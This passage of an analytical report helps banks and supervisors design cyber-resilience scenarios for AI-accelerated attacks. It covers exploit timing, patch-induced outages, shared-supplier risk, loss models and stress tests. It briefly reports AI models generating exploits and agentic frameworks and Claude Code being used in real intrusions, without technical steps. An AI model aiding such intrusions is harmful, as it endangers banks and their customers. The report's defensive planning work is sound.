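The low rate of exploitation might not last, because it comes from a period when writing an exploit took rare skill. An open-weight model can now turn public Firefox fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each, so attackers may find more flaws worth exploiting. The European Systemic Risk Board says AI models can also chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a flaw that a bank reasonably left for later may become dangerous when someone finds another to combine with it. Garrity cautions that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so any count for 2026 is provisional. A scenario planner could raise the exploited share from 1.4% to 5%. The example bank would then face 50 urgent repairs a month, still well within its capacity if it recognised which repairs were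 urgent.

### When attackers arrive first

Defenders have little time to fix the few flaws that attackers do use. Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers struck 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. The shortest reported times are for flaws with published, working demonstration code. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that attackers hit 91% of those flaws within 48 hours, and one after 35 minutes.

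Other measures produce very different figures. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a patch existed. The same average was 63 days after a patch in 2018 and one day before in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

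These figures can all be right, because they are measured from different starting points and cover different flaws. Averages are also sensitive to extremes. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and five others three days after their patches, the average time from patch to attack is minus 7.5 days, although five of the six attacks came after the patch. Studies of recent flaws also tend to overrepresent fast attacks, because the slower ones have not happened yet.

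For a scenario, the distribution of times from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation is more useful than any average. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 23% of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. A bank cannot prevent those attacks by patching, however quickly it patches. For most other flaws on internet-facing systems, a planner should allow between one day and one week from publication to exploitation.

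CISA now tells US federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. Few organisations can repair flaws that quickly. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median repair time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February, before the surge, so current repair times could be shorter or longer.

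AI is not yet the main reason for the speed. Mandiant's average had turned negative by 2024, well before Mythos Preview. AI played a part in the attack in only 8% of the threat reports in Rapid7's third-quarter data, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 argues that the AI-driven explosion in discovery is real but that a matching one in exploitation "hasn't materialized". In November, however, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks, which suggests that this is changing. Banks already had very little time to spare before AI began to reduce it.

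An intrusion turns into an outage when the attacker encrypts or destroys something the bank needs, or when the bank disconnects its own systems to stop the attacker getting further. In 2025 at least two groups of attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before patches were available, and three more used them after Microsoft released patches in late July. One financially motivated group used the flaws to install ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. According to the ESRB, a bank that detects an intruder must choose between investigating first, which gives the attacker more time, and letting automated defences cut systems off at once, which risks halting its own operations. A scenario should make the team take that decision, and should count a shutdown by the bank itself as an outage because customers will see it as one.

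### Patches and published details as guides

A bank that was not attacked before a patch came out can still be attacked afterwards, because attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch. If they need a day to build an exploit, a bank that takes three weeks to install the patch is exposed for 20 days.

Hiring more engineers shortens the period of exposure only up to a point. If attackers can exploit a flaw after one day but a payments system needs at least five days to test the patch, the bank is exposed for at least four days however many people it employs. The ESRB calls this an unpatchable time window. The bank then needs a defence that works without the patch, such as taking the system off the internet or limiting who can connect to it. Palo Alto Networks recommends "virtual patching", in which security tools block attempts to exploit a known flaw while the patch is being tested. The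 company sells such tools, so a bank should check in an exercise whether they stop an attack it cares about.

Publishing a flaw's details gives attackers a guide even when no patch exists. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) describes a new policy at Google's vulnerability research team, which will shorten the 90-day period to 30 days in 2028. The policy is defensible because a deadline pushes the software maker to act, and secrecy protects users less than it used to if attackers' models can find the same flaw. Independent discovery does happen. By September, Garrity had counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

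The policy works badly for maintainers who are already overwhelmed. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and a 90-day period for the last of those ended on 20 August. By November, 629 patches were known. Even if all of them were for flaws in that batch, about 60% of the batch still had no known patch more than five months after disclosure. Some of those will be false alarms or flaws that the maintainers consider harmless. But if a bank depends on a project whose maintainers are overwhelmed, its scenario should include a flaw that is public and won't be patched. The bank would have to repair the code itself, replace the component or run without it.

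### Repairs that cause the outage

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which the ESRB describes as the largest operational incident in history, was caused by a faulty update, not an attacker. CrowdStrike withdrew the update the same day, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

The CrowdStrike update was a routine change to threat-detection settings. It did not fix a vulnerability, and the company was not rushing to keep up with a surge of flaws. The case is therefore of little use for estimating how often rushed patches fail, but it does show that recovering from a faulty update can take much longer than withdrawing it.

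The Bank of England warned in July that faster and more frequent patching raises the risk of disruption if firms manage it badly. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an outage at the bank in the backlog example, and each repair requires one change. At 220 repairs a month, the bank can expect 2.6 outages a year. At 400 a month, it can expect 4.8. If it reached 400 by shortening its tests, and that doubled the failure rate, it can expect 9.6. These failure rates are invented, and a bank should use its own, but the extra capacity that clears the backlog in 12 months instead of 117 clearly also brings more outages.

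Bundling fixes into one update reduces the number of changes but makes each one riskier. If one fix in a cumulative Windows update breaks a payments application, the bank may have to remove the whole update and reopen every flaw that it had closed. In a demanding scenario, this would happen during an attack. The team would have to choose between leaving payments down and removing the update, which would restore payments but make an intrusion likely because attackers are already using one of the flaws it fixed.

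The usual protection against a faulty patch is to install it on a few machines first. A one-day trial on 5% of machines would catch a fault that crashes every computer, but it would leave the rest exposed for one more day. For most flaws, that delay is acceptable. For an internet-facing system with a public exploit, a day may be too long, and the bank might do better to disconnect the system during the trial. The bank should also find out which suppliers can change its software without letting it run a trial first.

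### When the same failure hits many banks

Any of these failures is more serious in technology that many banks use. The ESRB notes that financial institutions often run the same or very similar technology, so one flaw could lead to a cluster of successful attacks, whose size would depend on how widely the product is used. In autumn 2026, a flaw in Brotli, a component that compresses data, affected three versions of the operating system in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls and one of the company's cloud security tools. Banks with those firewalls depended on Brotli, possibly without knowing it.

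A calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year, and the outages are independent. The chance that exactly *k* banks suffer one is

C(10, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of ten. Adding up the results for three or more banks gives about 0.09%, or roughly one year in 1,200.

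Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from one supplier they all use. The supplier has a 1% chance of failing during the year, and if it does, all ten banks go down. Each bank also has a risk of about 1% from its own separate causes. The chance of three or more outages is now the 1% from the supplier plus about 0.01% from coincidence, or about 1%, which is nearly 12 times as high as before.

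No individual bank would notice the difference, because its own risk is 2% in both cases. The ten banks together can also expect one outage every five years on average either way. Years with no outage are more common with the shared supplier (89%, compared with 82%), so a long quiet period is no evidence that the banks' risks are separate.

In the model, extra risk does more harm at the supplier than at the banks. If faster discovery of flaws doubles the supplier's risk, the chance of three or more outages rises from 1.0% to 2%. If it instead doubles each bank's own risk and leaves the supplier's unchanged, the chance rises only to 1.1%. An authority concerned with the whole system would therefore learn more from testing the supplier than from testing the ten banks again.

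In practice, a supplier's failure rarely stops every customer, since some banks have an alternative. But alternatives don't change the result much unless they are common. If five of the ten banks can switch to another supplier, a failure still stops the other five, and the chance of three or more outages stays at about 1%. It falls back to roughly 0.09% only when eight can switch, and the alternatives won't work as planned if all eight banks have chosen the same one.

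Banks do not always know which suppliers and software they share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most EU banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and open-source components. A planner can write the scenario without knowing every shared dependency. For example, the planner could assume that the country's main card processor is down for every bank for two days, then check which of the bank's fallbacks would still work with every other bank's customers trying to use them too.

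## Kinds of scenario and what each can show

A two-day failure of a country's main card processor can be a story for a board to discuss, one of several possible futures, an entry in a calculation of expected losses, the opening message of a drill, or an outcome whose possible causes a bank wants to find. Each use needs a different kind of scenario, and a bank that picks the wrong kind may not learn what it wanted to know, even if it works carefully.

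| Kind of scenario | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exploratory narrative | What might happen that we have not thought of? |
| Grid | Which uncertainties would change what we do? |
| Loss scenario | How much might we lose, and how often? |
| Reverse stress test | What would it take to make us fail? |
| Live exercise | Can our people and systems do what our plans say? |

### Exploratory narratives

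An exploratory narrative follows one course of events from cause to effect. Its writers choose a starting change, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ask people across the organisation what they would see and do next. Someone in payments may point out that the fraud checks depend on a system the security team has just proposed to disconnect. Narratives are good at revealing such dependencies, and they need no data.

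Authorities use scenarios to decide what to test. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes an April 2026 letter from Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability. Breeden described work on how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, which would help the Bank's stress tests cover a wide range of plausible outcomes. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* reported that AI turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, but that the Bank had not decided. This type of exercise follows a shock across the financial sector instead of testing institutions one by one.

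Besides hacking, officials' concerns included a collapse in AI share prices and trading agents that all react to a market fall in the same way. A narrative can combine such events. For example, a cyber attack might stop a bank's payments in the same week that falling AI shares make its lenders nervous.

A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. A story with six steps, each 70% likely given the steps before it, has only a 12% chance of happening. A bank that prepares for that exact sequence will probably have prepared for the wrong one. It would do better to prepare for effects that recur across many stories, such as the loss of customer records.

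### Grids

Planners build a grid by picking a few uncertain variables, giving each two or three values and working through the combinations. The Bank of England's July scenarios combine three variables in this way. Two values for each would give eight combinations, and the Bank described three of them.

A smaller grid shows how the method helps with a decision. It gives how many months attackers have a new model before the bank adapts to it.

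| | Attackers get the model at once | Attackers get it after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Bank adapts in nine months | 9 months exposed | 3 months exposed |
| Bank adapts in three months | 3 months exposed | 0 months exposed |

Adapting faster helps in both columns, so the bank can start on it without first deciding whether a leak is likely. A measure that helped only after a leak would be harder to justify, because its value would depend on the probability of a leak, which nobody knows.

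The four cells are not equally likely, although the grid gives them equal space. For instance, the left-hand column becomes more likely after a large jump, because the model is then more worth stealing. Grids also grow quickly. Five variables with three values each give 243 combinations. Planners can keep the number down by dropping any variable that would not change a decision. But a grid leaves out any variable they didn't think of, so it helps to write some narratives first.

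### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario attaches a frequency and an amount of money to an event. Naim and Baruh, in *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview, describe a method that Patrick Naim's company, Elseware, developed and sells. Nedim Baruh heads operational risk measurement at the US bank JPMorganChase. The method has three parts:

- Exposure is the set of resources that an event could affect, such as systems, people or transactions.
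- Occurrence is the probability of the event.
- Impact is the cost when the event affects a resource.

If a bank has 20 services, each with a 2% chance of a serious outage in a year, and an outage costs £5 million, the average annual loss is 20 × 0.02 × £5 million, or £2 million. If the services fail independently, the bank will have at least one outage in about a third of years. If all 20 run on one platform with a 2% chance of failing as a whole, the average loss is still £2 million, but the bank loses nothing in 98 years out of 100, on average, and £100 million in each of the other two. Similarly, Naim says cyber risk cannot be assessed workstation by workstation, because an intruder on one machine can often reach the rest.

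Real outages also vary in number and cost, so modellers treat the year's total loss as the sum of a random number of random losses:

*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of outages in the year and each *X* is the cost of one outage. The average of *S* is the average number of outages multiplied by their average cost. To study bad years, a modeller usually simulates many thousands of years on a computer, drawing a number of outages for each year and a cost for each outage, then adding up the costs. The 99.9th percentile is the loss that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeds.

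AI could change either the number of outages or their cost. The next table starts with a bank that averages 0.4 outages a year, each independent of the others. Nine in ten outages cost £4 million, and one in ten is severe and costs £44 million.

| | Outages a year | Severe share | Average annual loss | Chance of a severe outage in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 10% | £3.2m | 3.9% |
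| Attackers succeed twice as often | 0.8 | 10% | £6.4m | 7.7% |
| Attackers get further into the network | 0.4 | 30% | £6.4m | 11.3% |

The average loss doubles whether attackers succeed more often or get further into the bank's systems. But a severe outage becomes about twice as likely in the first case and almost three times as likely in the second. A bank that allows for AI by simply doubling its average loss has not decided which case it is preparing for.

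#### The capital models that banks gave up

For more than a decade, regulators let some banks use models like this to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, introduced the option in 2004 as the "advanced measurement approach". A bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in 1,000. It could base its estimate on data about its own and other banks' losses, scenarios and an assessment of its controls. According to Naim, the dominant method was entirely backward-looking, and banks used scenarios mainly to add artificial points to the loss data.

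No bank had anything like 1,000 years of records. A modeller with ten years of losses had to choose a curve and extend it far beyond the data, and two curves that fitted those ten years equally well could give very different answers. The Basel Committee decided that the models were too complex and that their results were too hard to compare. In December 2017 it replaced them with a standardised formula, due to start in 2022. It later postponed the start to 2023, and many countries adopted the formula later still:

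*capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier*

The business indicator is a measure of the bank's income. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €3 billion has a component of €420 million (€120 million plus €300 million). The multiplier then adjusts this figure according to the bank's average losses over the past ten years. National authorities may fix the multiplier at one, as the EU and the UK have done, which takes the bank's loss history out of the calculation.

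The formula doesn't measure what attackers can do. If a new AI model doubled the number of successful attacks tomorrow, the bank's requirement would still be €420 million. With the multiplier fixed at one, the requirement wouldn't change even after the losses occurred, unless the bank's income or the rules changed.

The Bank of England found that capital can absorb losses but does not reduce the effects of operational disruption (Wiles, *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*). The €420 million could compensate customers whose wages arrived late, but it could not make the payments system work. Banks now use loss scenarios for their own capital assessments, resilience work and recovery planning, where they have more freedom to consider future risks.

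#### When the attacker changes

Past losses are a poor guide when attackers improve, because an average over many years responds slowly. The example bank has averaged 0.4 outages a year for ten years when attackers' better tools double the true rate to 0.8. After a year at the new rate, its ten-year average would typically be 0.44, little more than half the true rate. There is also a 45% chance of no outages in that first year, in which case the average would fall. Even after five years, the average would typically reach only 0.6, and AI capability would have advanced further long before then.

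Klaus and Wendelborn (2025) point out in *Cyber threats to financial stability in a complex geopolitical landscape* that nobody knows the precise number of cyber attacks. The database they used draws on public sources such as newspaper reports, and they caution that it probably does not fully represent the real threats. They also note that the banking sector has much less experience of cyber crises than of financial ones.

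Some AI-assisted attacks on banks have now been documented. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) relays a report by the security company CrowdStrike about a hack on South Korean banks. A person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. One case shows that such an attack is possible, but is far too little evidence to estimate how often it will happen.

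Naim and Baruh reply that a structured guess is easier to challenge than an unstructured one. In the older practice Baruh describes, experts sat in a room and estimated how bad an event would be. If they said $1 billion, the bank's reviewers had no good way to find out how they had reached that figure. With a structured scenario, a reviewer can dispute one assumption at a time. For example, the security team might accept the 0.4 outages a year in the table above but argue that round-the-clock monitoring would keep the severe share well below 30%, and the bank could then test the monitoring.

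This is a good defence of the method, but structuring the judgements does not supply the missing evidence. Baruh concedes that it is hard to show such judgements are sound when the events are so rare. Naim warns against false precision and recommends reasonable orders of magnitude. For AI-enabled attacks, "between 0.4 and 4 outages a year" reflects the uncertainty better than "0.83". If the bank would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it does not need a better estimate.

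Naim's company is also experimenting with using AI to challenge people's estimates. A person might estimate a 5% chance that attackers will flood a service with traffic and disrupt it for more than four hours. The AI then searches for evidence against that estimate. A report of hundreds of such attacks would not settle whether the estimate is wrong, because many of them may have caused much shorter disruption. Naim would not ask a language model for the probability itself, because its answers vary between attempts and it relies on existing knowledge, which is a serious weakness when the attack is new.

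In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models that split cyber attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Many of the inputs are judgements made by experts or by language models simulating experts. Such models are more useful for finding the step where better AI would do the most damage than for setting a budget.

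#### One event, many claims

Insurers use loss scenarios to look for accumulation, where one event leads to claims on many policies. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 business customers, each covered for up to £2 million if a technology supplier fails. If 300 of them rely on the same cloud provider, one outage could cost the insurer £600 million.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a much larger example in October 2023, in which a hypothetical attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The figure is an average of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Insurers would pay only a small part of this because most of the losses would be uninsured. To estimate its own losses, an insurer has to go through its policies and find out which customers depend on the system, and a precise total produced without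 that information would be falsely reassuring.

*G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers approved discussion-based drills on frontier AI in October, and that the planned scenarios closely resemble the cyber catastrophes insurers have modelled for years.

### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. The team first defines failure in terms of the service, for example "customers cannot make payments for three days". It then lists the smallest combinations of losses that would produce that result.

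Suppose a bank can run payments from either its main site or its backup site, but both rely on one system to check staff logins. Payments would stop for three days if the bank lost both sites for that long, or if it lost the login system and needed more than three days to rebuild it. The team next asks what could cause each combination. If the same administrator's password controls both sites, an intruder who stole it could destroy them together, so the backup offers much less protection than it seems to. Such a theft is well within the abilities of current models, as the Zero Energy test showed.

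This method suits a shock of unknown size because the bank asks how much better attackers would need to be to cause a failure, which doesn't require guessing how much better they will become. If the bank can rebuild its login system in two days from clean backups but needs six days without them, the important threshold is whether an intruder can reach the backups. The bank can then separate the backups from the main network, regardless of how the next model scores on tests.

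Reverse tests can also mislead. Every organisation fails under a bad enough combination of events, so finding one does not show that guarding against it is worth the money. The team may also stop when it reaches a familiar cause, such as a stolen laptop, and miss a faulty update that would have the same effect. The result also depends on how the team defines failure. Banks often define it as running out of money, but a bank could stay solvent through a week when no customer could use their account.

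### Live exercises

In a live exercise, people respond to events as they unfold. The cheapest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator reads out messages and managers say what they would do. A sector simulation adds other firms and the authorities. In a technical recovery test, engineers actually restore a system from its backups. In CBEST, accredited testers try to get through a firm's real defences. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, this tests whether the firm can detect and respond to intruders as well as keep them out.

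The UK has run sector simulations for years. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) describes a November 2018 simulation of a long, broad cyber attack. Its *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes another, in which a major infrastructure failure would force the whole sector to shut down and restart. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a partnership between the authorities and the industry, developed the 2024 simulation and ran the October 2026 simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider.

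An exercise is most realistic when participants have to make decisions without all the facts, as they would in a real incident. The UK's 2026 stress test for general insurers gives participants new facts in stages, according to CyberCube, an analytics company that followed the test. A team in a staged exercise has to decide, for example, whether to disconnect a supplier before it knows whether the supplier has been hacked. If the assumptions are fixed instead, the team can spend weeks preparing a polished answer.

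Live exercises can also reveal conflicts between plans that look sound separately. The FCA and the Ministry of Defence put about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence through a simulated attack that combined false satellite navigation signals, damage to several subsea cables and a cyber attack on a cable landing station. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that many plans firms had designed on their own failed. Participants knew where their own firms were weak, but they were less sure of identifying the risks that several firms had in common. The FCA told firms to check whether a backup would still work if everyone switched to it at once, which a firm cannot tell from its own plan alone.

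But people in an exercise usually know that it is one. They are at their desks, the right colleagues are available, and a manager can say "we restore from backup" without anyone checking that the backup works. Test attacks on real systems are a better check. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts them with the US focus on discussion exercises, and quotes UK regulators' 2025 finding of gaps in firms' "foundational cyber defenses". These tests are still limited, because no bank will let testers wipe its working payments system to time the recovery.

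### What the supervisory tests found

The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test examined what firms would do if they could no longer trust their payment records. In the scenario, an attacker with help from an insider changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments. The firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. Participation was voluntary, firms worked through the test on paper, and no firm passed or failed (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023, *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*). Firms could adapt the scenario to their own systems as long as they kept it equally severe.

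The main problems were in coordination and capacity. Firms needed a way to make joint decisions at night or at the weekend, and prewritten messages for customers. They had to check whether alternative payment systems could carry the extra volume. They also needed a source of clean data, because sending corrupted payment instructions through a second system spreads the errors. Where payments could not arrive on time, emergency cash or larger overdrafts could reduce the harm. The Bank also revised its limit on payment disruption because of the results.

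In 2024 the Bank turned to wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial institutions. Participants modelled three versions of an attack on transaction settlement: suspected, confirmed and longer-lasting. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that some firms chose to process no transactions during the disruption. Some thought that processing a few would make it harder to reconcile the records later. Others believed that the duty to treat customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some payments.

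The FCA replied that putting the most important payments first was unlikely to break its rules, and that processing them strictly in order of submission was more likely to. This finding was valuable because no technical test would have uncovered it. A firm with working backups could still have stopped every payment because its staff misread a rule.

Disconnection raised a similar problem. Cutting the link to a compromised system protects a firm from infection, but A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) notes that it also stops further transactions. The Bank wanted firms to find out whether they could keep a reduced connection. It also published planning tools that other firms can adapt.

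The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a larger test in 2024, with 109 banks. In its scenario, every preventive measure failed and an attack severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to actually recover their IT systems, prove that the recovery had worked and receive a visit from supervisors. The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Among other things, it wanted banks to meet their own recovery targets and better estimate their losses and their dependence on suppliers. The results did not change its guidance on how much capital each bank should hold.

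About three-quarters of the banks therefore showed that they had plans, and one-quarter showed that they could carry out at least part of their plans. This kind of test would be more informative about an AI shock if more banks had to restore a system, even a small one.

The Bank's current test deals with disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. It began in April 2026 and will produce findings in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Later events support this choice of subject. On 20 October a power failure in Google Cloud's London region disrupted services at banks including Lloyds, HSBC and Revolut. Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026) reported that Revolut's customers had trouble withdrawing cash, making transfers and topping up cards. YAC News reports that more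 than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, and that since July regulators have been able to test the resilience of four global cloud providers.

Business Quarter reports that the 2027 test, which has a frontier AI scenario, will assess how individual institutions and the wider sector respond and restore their services. Like the earlier tests, it focuses on what happens after something has gone wrong.

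### Assuming the breach

The Bank's 2022 test and the ECB's test both had participants assume that their defences had failed. Security specialists call this "assuming the breach". The approach is also spreading among firms. Lai (2026) reports in *SGX fortifies its defences to ward off tomorrow’s outages* that the Singapore Exchange encourages a "breach mentality" among its staff.

The approach is especially useful when AI capability is changing quickly, because a scenario that begins with a specific flaw can be out of date within months. One that begins with "the customer database is unreadable and the intruder may still be inside" stays useful whichever flaw the intruder used. The approach also prevents a common evasion, in which the security team ends the exercise by arguing that the attack could never succeed, even though no bank can honestly promise to patch every flaw before attackers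 use it.

Recovery also helps with events that involve no attacker. A bank that can run payments without its cloud provider is better prepared for a power failure, a faulty update or a hack. In the FCA's exercise, firms said they wanted more certainty about threats before spending more. They can practise this kind of recovery without that certainty, because they would need it in all three cases.

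Designers who assume the breach still need to think about the attacker. A skilled intruder might corrupt the backups before destroying the database, return while engineers are rebuilding, or hit several banks in the same week. If the 2027 scenario assumes only that one bank loses one system for two days, calling the cause "frontier AI" will make no difference to the test. Designers have to build the effects of better AI into their assumptions about how far the intruder got, how many firms are in trouble and whether the attack is over.

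The frequency of outages also matters. A bank that can restore payments in two days may tolerate such an outage once in ten years. If cheaper attacks cause four a year, customers lose eight days of service a year, even if the bank recovers as quickly each time as it did in the test.

Assumed-breach tests are least helpful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. For example, a control might cost £1 million a year and halve the chance of a breach that would cost £40 million. If the chance without the control is 10% a year, the control saves an average of £2 million a year and is worth buying, but at 2% it saves only £400,000, less than it costs. An assumed-breach test can improve the £40 million estimate, but because it starts by assuming a breach, it cannot show how likely one is or whether the control halves that chance.

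The value of faster recovery also depends on how often breaches happen, but a bank can set a recovery target without knowing their frequency. It can decide the longest outage its customers could bear and make sure it can recover sooner. Prevention has no equally simple target, since no amount of spending brings the chance of a breach to zero.

Only tests that try to break in can provide evidence about prevention. CBEST cannot give an annual probability either, but it shows which controls fail against a capable attacker, and the Bank is updating it to reflect what attackers can now do. CBEST's 2025 findings suggest that if testers are still getting past a bank's basic defences, the bank should repair those before paying for anything more elaborate. An assumed-breach test would not have revealed those weaknesses.

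## How severe a scenario should be

A bank learns little from a recovery test that is too easy, such as losing one server for an hour, or too hard, such as losing every system for a year. Supervisors ask for something in between, a scenario that is "severe but plausible". The Bank of England still wants firms to base their recovery work on such scenarios, but it warned in July that frontier AI "may move the bar" by making faster, larger and more correlated disruption more credible.

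### What the standard means

The Bank's July report does not define "severe but plausible", and the rules behind it define the term only loosely. The FCA's Handbook requires firms to test their important services against a severe but plausible disruption, using circumstances that vary in nature, severity and length. Its examples include corrupted data, the loss of key staff or a supplier, and trouble at other firms. A 2021 supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, suggests drawing on past incidents and near misses, including those in other industries. A firm can make a scenario more severe by removing more of the resources a service needs, or by removing them for longer. Neither text specifies how long the disruption should last or how likely it should be.

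Firms therefore have to judge for themselves what is plausible. A workable rule is that every step in a scenario should have happened to someone or succeeded in a realistic test, and should lead to the next. A scenario in which an intruder steals an administrator's password and then wipes both of a bank's data centres fits this rule. It would no longer fit if the intruder wiped only one data centre and an unrelated fire destroyed the other that week, because it would depend on a coincidence.

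Someone can always make a worst-case scenario worse by adding a power cut, a second attacker or another week. No bank can afford to prepare for all of that, and managers who don't believe the scenario will not take its lessons seriously.

Some regulations use a stated probability instead. Insurers in the UK and the EU have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A year that bad has about a 5% chance of happening at least once in ten years. A fixed probability lets supervisors compare firms, but setting a scenario this way requires estimating how often bad events happen, which nobody can yet do for AI-enabled attacks.

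A simple calculation shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose a bank averages 0.08 serious outages a year, and the chance that an outage is still going halves with each day. The expected number of outages a year that last longer than *d* days is

0.08 × (½)^*d*

which falls to one in 200 at four days. If attackers succeed twice as often, the one-in-200 outage lasts five days, only one day more. If they succeed no more often but do more damage, so that the chance takes two days to halve, it lasts eight days.

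Those results depend on the assumed pattern. If the chance halved only each time the length doubled, twice as many successful attacks would mean an outage twice as long. No bank has enough long outages on record to know which pattern applies. Under the severe-but-plausible standard, a planner doesn't have to settle that question and can test a four-day outage, then an eight-day one, to see what fails.

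### How AI could raise the bar

The argument for more severe scenarios is that AI could make attacks faster and cheaper, so more of them would succeed. Many firms run the same software, so an attack that works on one will often work on others, and several firms could be in trouble at once. The ESRB notes, however, that the financial sector has mostly treated cyber incidents as local events affecting one institution at a time.

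Outages would overlap more often even if the firms shared no software. Suppose 20 banks each average one serious outage every ten years, each outage lasts two days, and the causes are unrelated. Two outages overlap if they start within two days of each other, so the expected number of overlaps a year is

190 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 4/365

where 190 is the number of possible pairs of banks and 4/365 is the four-day window as a share of the year. The answer is about 0.02, or one overlap every 48 years. If each bank's outages become four times as frequent, overlaps become 16 times as frequent, and one happens every three years. A coincidence that a planner could once reasonably leave out would then belong in the scenario.

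The ESRB calls this kind of risk "systematic", meaning that attackers hit many institutions independently. It uses "systemic" for attacks that together impair the financial system. Shared software makes systemic impairment more likely.

### What attackers did in late 2026

There is good evidence that attacks have become faster and cheaper. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions. Developers originally built these tools for authorised security testing. Martin reports that the NCSC found attackers with these frameworks worked more quickly than those without them, searched more exhaustively, learned instantly from failures and could operate cheaply at scale. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.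 The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

More attacks also seem to be succeeding. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. AI is the suspected cause of many of these breaches. However, the number of reports can exceed the number of attacks, because one breach at a supplier can lead many of its customers to report.

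Serious cyber incidents were increasing before the latest models appeared. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cited NCSC figures of over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Planners should therefore be wary of attributing all of this autumn's rise to AI.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The warning is evidence of which targets attackers choose, but it does not establish how many attackers got in or whether any essential service stopped. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years.

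There is much less evidence for correlated attacks. The weaknesses that the NCSC described were ordinary ones at individual organisations, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, rather than a single flaw in software that many firms shared. Banks do depend on the same technology, however. The Bank of England said in November that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank, warned that banks' reliance on a few suppliers carried systemic risks, according to trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

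The clearest cases of one failure disrupting many firms are the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, caused by a faulty update, and the Google Cloud outage of October 2026, caused by a power failure. Attackers could produce the same effect by breaking into a similar supplier, and AI agents already break into individual companies. Simultaneous disruption at several banks is therefore plausible under the rule above, even though AI-enabled attackers have not yet caused it on that scale.

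### The case for leaving the bar where it is

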